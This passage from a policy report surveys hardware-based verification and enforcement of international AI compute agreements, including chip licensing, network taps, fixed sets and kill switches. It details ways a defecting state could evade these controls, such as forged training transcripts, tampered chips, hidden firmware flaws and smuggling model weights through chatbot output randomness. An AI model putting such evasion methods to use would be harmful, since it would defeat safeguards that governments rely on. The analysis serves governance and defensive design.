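The most serious gap is that a violator could try to fake a training transcript by constructing a false history that leads to the same weights as the forbidden run. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method that checked training records by rerunning segments of the training, and a government might use more compute on the forgery than on the training.

Shavit offers partial defences. Requiring every run to start from weights generated by a known random process would stop an owner from passing off one long run as several short ones. Owners could also register their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know which weights the chips will record. But registration is hard to apply to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. Baker and colleagues list further tests, such as whether each checkpoint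 has memorised the data it saw most recently, but none of them rules out a new kind of forgery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the method as needing research and development.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI training. Until someone finds a way to do so, Shavit accepts that the parties must exempt some chips, so the guarantee covers only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor. Even exempting 0.1% of 20 million H100s could be too much, because those 20,000 chips could complete the run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP in about six months.

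Older chips may lack the necessary security features, and their owners may be unable to add them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Newer chips can also be physically tampered with. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. Inspection may not work if the chipmaker has helped its government by building in a hidden way to switch off the recording. Ordinary security hardware has a poor record even against weak attackers. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

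### Adding other sources of evidence

In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues respond to these weaknesses by proposing six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip computed | Chipmakers may be untrustworthy; older chips may need replacing |
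| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Imprecise; needs a defence against faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A violator can choose a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
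| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors support compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the declared work required and subtract them from the total available. If too few hours remain for a forbidden run, the owner has complied. The accounts need to be very accurate. In a country with a million H100s, an unexplained 1% of chip-hours is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to complete the same run in about a year.

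The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. A large project also has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that witnesses will provide less protection as AI systems take over more of the engineering. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

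Network taps are now among the most fully specified of these layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet where an owner could hide a message, evens out the timing, and sends the inspectors a hash of the contents. The owner stores the contents and must later produce, inside a secure facility, any part the inspectors ask for. An optical splitter also gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Each side can therefore check the other's equipment without trusting its processors.

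Because the taps sit outside the chips, inspectors can fit them to existing data centres and do not need to trust the chips' firmware. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at a data centre's boundary would add less than 0.01% to its total cost, and taps on its internal optical links about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the boundary and about $20 million to $150 million for the internal links.

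Nobody has yet tested the complete boundary device. It is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the building, and would not stop the training itself. Keeping the results in is difficult if the data centre serves a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers vary slightly at random and an owner could use the variation to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could export a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

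Internal taps would observe training more directly, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. They would probably have to sample this traffic rather than record it all, and the short copper cables inside server racks are hard to tap. Either kind of tap also needs guards and sensors to ensure that data has no other way out.

### What else inspectors would learn

Any inspection that reassures one government may expose another's secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten's review covers only technical feasibility and leaves this problem out, but the problem has blocked agreements before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did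 not ban underground tests.

An AI data centre may serve a commercial chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency at once. Inspectors checking for a forbidden run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis increases this risk, because even a series of simple compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments that fear spying restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more intrusive inspections.

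The technical replies are all meant to reveal the answer without revealing the data behind it. Shavit's trusted cluster reports only whether a transcript passed, and the network taps send only hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, goes further by letting no confidential data leave the monitored site, even encrypted. It would audit random samples in an isolated environment that releases only facts agreed in advance. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using security features already built into some AI chips.

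Daley doubts that such methods will work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole inspection system. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

The replies are more convincing for model weights and training data than for facts about a country's capacity, which a chip registry discloses anyway. Baker and colleagues consider disclosing capacity less damaging, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

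Timing may be the larger difficulty. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods needed years of research, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on inspectors' visits, which expose more confidential information than other methods would.

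Checking for false alarms adds further delay. A hash may fail to match because someone cheated or because a stray particle flipped one bit in memory, and the working draft calls for an agreed series of steps to establish which. If those steps took two months, the alarm in the earlier example would have to come by month 6 instead of month 8, and the number of samples needed would rise from 20,600 to about 29,000 a year. If a government expels the inspectors, there is no such doubt to resolve, but other governments have only as long to respond as its chips take to complete a run. With 100,000 H100s already installed, a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP takes 37 days.

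## Limiting what chips can do after a country defects

Inspections can show other governments that a country has defected, but they do not slow its chips. To slow a forbidden run, the parties need a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), which is a feature built into a chip, its firmware or its casing that limits what the chip can do.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), analyses two such limits, offline licensing and the "fixed set". It considers them for export control, since companies might be able to sell a chip abroad without the usual restrictions if it could not contribute to the kinds of training that worry the US government. An international agreement could use the same mechanisms, but they would have to withstand attempts by governments, as well as smugglers, to defeat them.

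### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows unless it receives a fresh signed licence. It does not need a permanent network connection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the parts, which work together like this:

1. A licensing authority writes a licence for one chip and a set amount of work, and signs it with a secret key.
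2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the licence's serial number, so the owner cannot forge, share or reuse a licence.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for example in arithmetic operations, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor).
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

In RAND's version of an expiring licence, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence runs out, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Intel has used a similar system to unlock chip features for paying customers. An expiring licence is harder to evade than an "off" signal, which a defector could block by unplugging a cable.

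Suppose licences last 30 days, and a country with 100,000 H100s defects on the day it loads new licences. If the authority refuses to issue more, the country can finish 30 days of the 145-day run calculated earlier, or about a fifth. The other 115 days of work would take more than 31 years at 1% speed. A hidden stock of 20,000 H100s would finish only 4% of the run before its licences expired, and the authority could stop the chips without finding them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest withholding licences when a government says it has lost some chips and nobody can tell whether it has hidden them.

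The same licences would do little against a smaller run. The 100,000 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, one day before their licences expired. To keep the defector to 10^25 FLOP, licences would have to last less than three days, and honest owners would have to renew them more than a hundred times a year. If licences limit computation rather than time, an owner can save up the allowance by leaving chips idle. Those licences would therefore also need an expiry date, and the chips would need a clock that the owner cannot reset.

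Licences also have no effect until the authority has a reason to refuse one. If the other parties discover a secret run on day 60, just after a renewal, the chips will keep working until day 90. Requiring a passed inspection before each renewal would help, but a late or disputed inspection could then shut down a data centre that is following the rules.

### Fixed sets

A fixed set is a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data quickly only with each other. Large training runs need fast links because the chips constantly share results. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip is authorised to connect only to others in its pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is slow. The chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit communication outside the pod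 to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

A fixed set limits a country from the day it defects, whether or not anyone has noticed the violation. With a single pod of 256 H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3 years, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take about 31 years. But a country with 100,000 chips would have about 390 pods, and it could try to use them together over the slow links between pods.

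New training methods make that easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A link of 1 gigabyte per second would take 33 minutes to carry it, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But the scattered computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and warns that fixed sets may rapidly lose their effect. The largest decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, so a fixed set would probably still delay a frontier run today, but it might not by the time chips limited to fixed sets were common.

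A defector could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between pods, whereas it would have to unlock every chip it wanted to use to escape offline licensing.

### How long the protection lasts

How long licences delay a defector depends on how quickly it can defeat them. The cases in the table all use the same 100,000 H100s and 30-day licences, and differ only in what happens to the protection. The figures of six months and 500 chips a day are illustrations, not estimates.

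| What happens to the protection | Time to finish the 145-day run |
|---|---|
| The defector already knows a flaw that unlocks every chip | 145 days |
| Technicians unlock 500 chips a day after the licences expire | 245 days |
| The defector finds a flaw in every chip six months after expiry | 325 days |
| The protection holds | About 32 years |

The worst case is a flaw that a government finds in advance and keeps secret, because the other parties will believe they have years when they have less than five months. Physical attacks on individual chips are less dangerous. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that repeating the work on thousands would be economically implausible, and that a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture is the more serious threat because it could affect an entire production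 run.

Controls could build on features of today's chips, such as the H100, which already counts its operations and checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other, and the RAND researchers found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each able to stop a part the chip needs, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls that budget tight, because defences against electrical attacks would make each block larger.

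Some researchers would settle for chips that show evidence of tampering. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends this as a first step in places where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, with "tamper-proofing" to follow in later generations. Evidence of tampering deters a government that wants to keep its violation secret, but it does not slow one that has already expelled the inspectors. A chip's protection delays that government only for as long as it takes to break.

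### Chips with rules that governments can change

Licences and fixed sets each impose one kind of limit, whereas a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would let governments agree on new rules after the chips are in use. The original proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody can bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers can change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea further in *Interim Report* (2024).

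The design puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. It monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out, and can block a computation that breaks the rules, such as a training run above a FLOP limit. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable it. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure.

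Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. An international body could also test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in every thousand, it would have a 63% chance of finding a bad device in a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. It would almost certainly detect a compromised batch large enough for a frontier training run. However, a country might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system.

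### Enforced or only verified

Governments could use FlexHEGs just to verify what chips are doing, or also to enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple game between two rival powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an unrestricted race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the first to defect otherwise wins with probability w, the agreement is stable when

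U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, defecting is worth more than cooperating only if the defector's chance of winning is above 74%. In a verified agreement, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the violation, so the defector's chance stays fairly close to 50%. At exactly 50%, defecting is worth 0.68, while cooperating is worth 1. In an enforced agreement, a secret bypass gives the defector the longer lead described earlier. If that raised its chance of winning to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would no longer be stable.

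Enforcement can lengthen both the breakout time and the time the other parties need to respond. Aarne and Petrie prefer verification except in a world where breaking the rules at scale for a few hours could bring decisive power or cause a catastrophe. Near-real-time verification would then be too slow, and only limits already in force on the chips would help. They did not find this scenario plausible in April 2025.

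The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If U is 2 and the risk of catastrophe stays at 10%, the 74% threshold falls to 56%. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat by a human rival. This preference makes racing more attractive than the model implies. Their ranking of the two kinds of agreement is more robust than the numbers because it depends on how quickly the injured party can free its own chips.

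### Who can switch the chips off

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would give both the United States and China the power to stop AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either government stop them at any time. Alexander notes that this technology might not be ready in time, so the parties might have to begin with cruder kill switches. Plan A also proposes concentrating compute in countries outside the agreement, according to *5 plan a scenarios*, a post on LessWrong. That would make tampering harder because a defector would first have to seize the chips.

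Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that anyone who gained control of a kill switch could shut down chips on which whole industries depend. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, but that answer applies only to location checks. Offline licensing is a kill switch by design, though its defenders can point out that the chip accepts no command to stop. A thief with the authority's signing key could license forbidden chips, but could not cancel a licence already loaded. But an attacker who kept the authority from issuing licences would slow every chip within 30 days, as licences expired. Longer licences would allow more time for repairs, but would also give a defector more time to train models.

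The authority might also abuse its power. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes letting American officials disable chips remotely as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept a licence signed by any one of several major governments, so that a chip would shut off only if all of them withheld licences. But a major power that defected could then license its own chips. Plan A's arrangement can stop such a defector, but it also lets either government halt the other's chips without cause. No signing rule between two rivals can both stop a defector's chips and prevent shutdowns without cause.

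A government that had secretly freed its own chips could use its veto to block approval of everyone else's. To reduce the damage, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of governments could extend rules that are about to expire, or that the veto could cover only chips used for AI research. Chips that serve finished models would then keep running under fixed rules that prevent them from doing research, though Aarne and Petrie expect such rules to be very hard to build into early versions.

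Buyers may prefer chips that no foreign government can stop, so if only American chips had the feature, other countries would have a reason to buy from Huawei or develop their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, rather than technology, as the main obstacle, and suggests that chipmakers would find one international standard easier than several national ones. Another CNAS report, from December 2024, recommends exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. That could persuade Nvidia to add the features, since it wants to sell more chips. It wouldn't necessarily persuade buyers who could get unrestricted chips elsewhere, so an agreement would have to cover Chinese chips too.

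Critics have also called Plan A a global surveillance state. Alexander compares its rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. He estimates that the rules would move AI chips from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. Phones and laptops would stay outside the system, since training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. If consumer hardware production were on course to double, governments might have to tax it or require redesigned chips. He accepts that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models (those that anyone can download) is a real loss of freedom.

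This is a good answer to the objection about surveillance, because the inspections apply to only a few large companies. The comparison with medicines does not extend to the off switch, which could let a foreign government shut down chips across America, a power no foreign government has over American pharmacies.

### Development time and the chips already sold

Chip-level operating licences were still a proposal in September 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Secure, Governable Chips* estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about 4 years more. If work began in December 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

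Meanwhile, companies would keep selling chips without them. If global computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the unrestricted stock would grow to about 6 times its present size during 18 months of development, or to more than 100 times during 4 years. Growth may well slow before then, but starting early could still matter more than perfecting the design.

New firmware might bring some existing chips under control sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that could be ready within a year for chips that verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure permanent memory. Attacks on it might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. However, an owner who plans to defect has a strong reason not to install the update. Inspectors would have to check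 that each chip had it, and they could check only the chips they knew about.

For the rest, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by a recall of some chips to add the new protections. They expect high coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips, but they do not think a census could prove that no government has a secret data centre.

New sales could add to the problem. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year (IFP 2026). A million H200s, which are at least as fast as H100s, would be 50 times the hidden stock that a two-year breakout time allows. If China declared them, inspectors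 could monitor them, but nobody outside China could switch them off.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would be offered cloud access instead. A cloud company can already cut off a customer's access to chips by closing the customer's account. This works against a defecting government only if the data centre is outside its territory.
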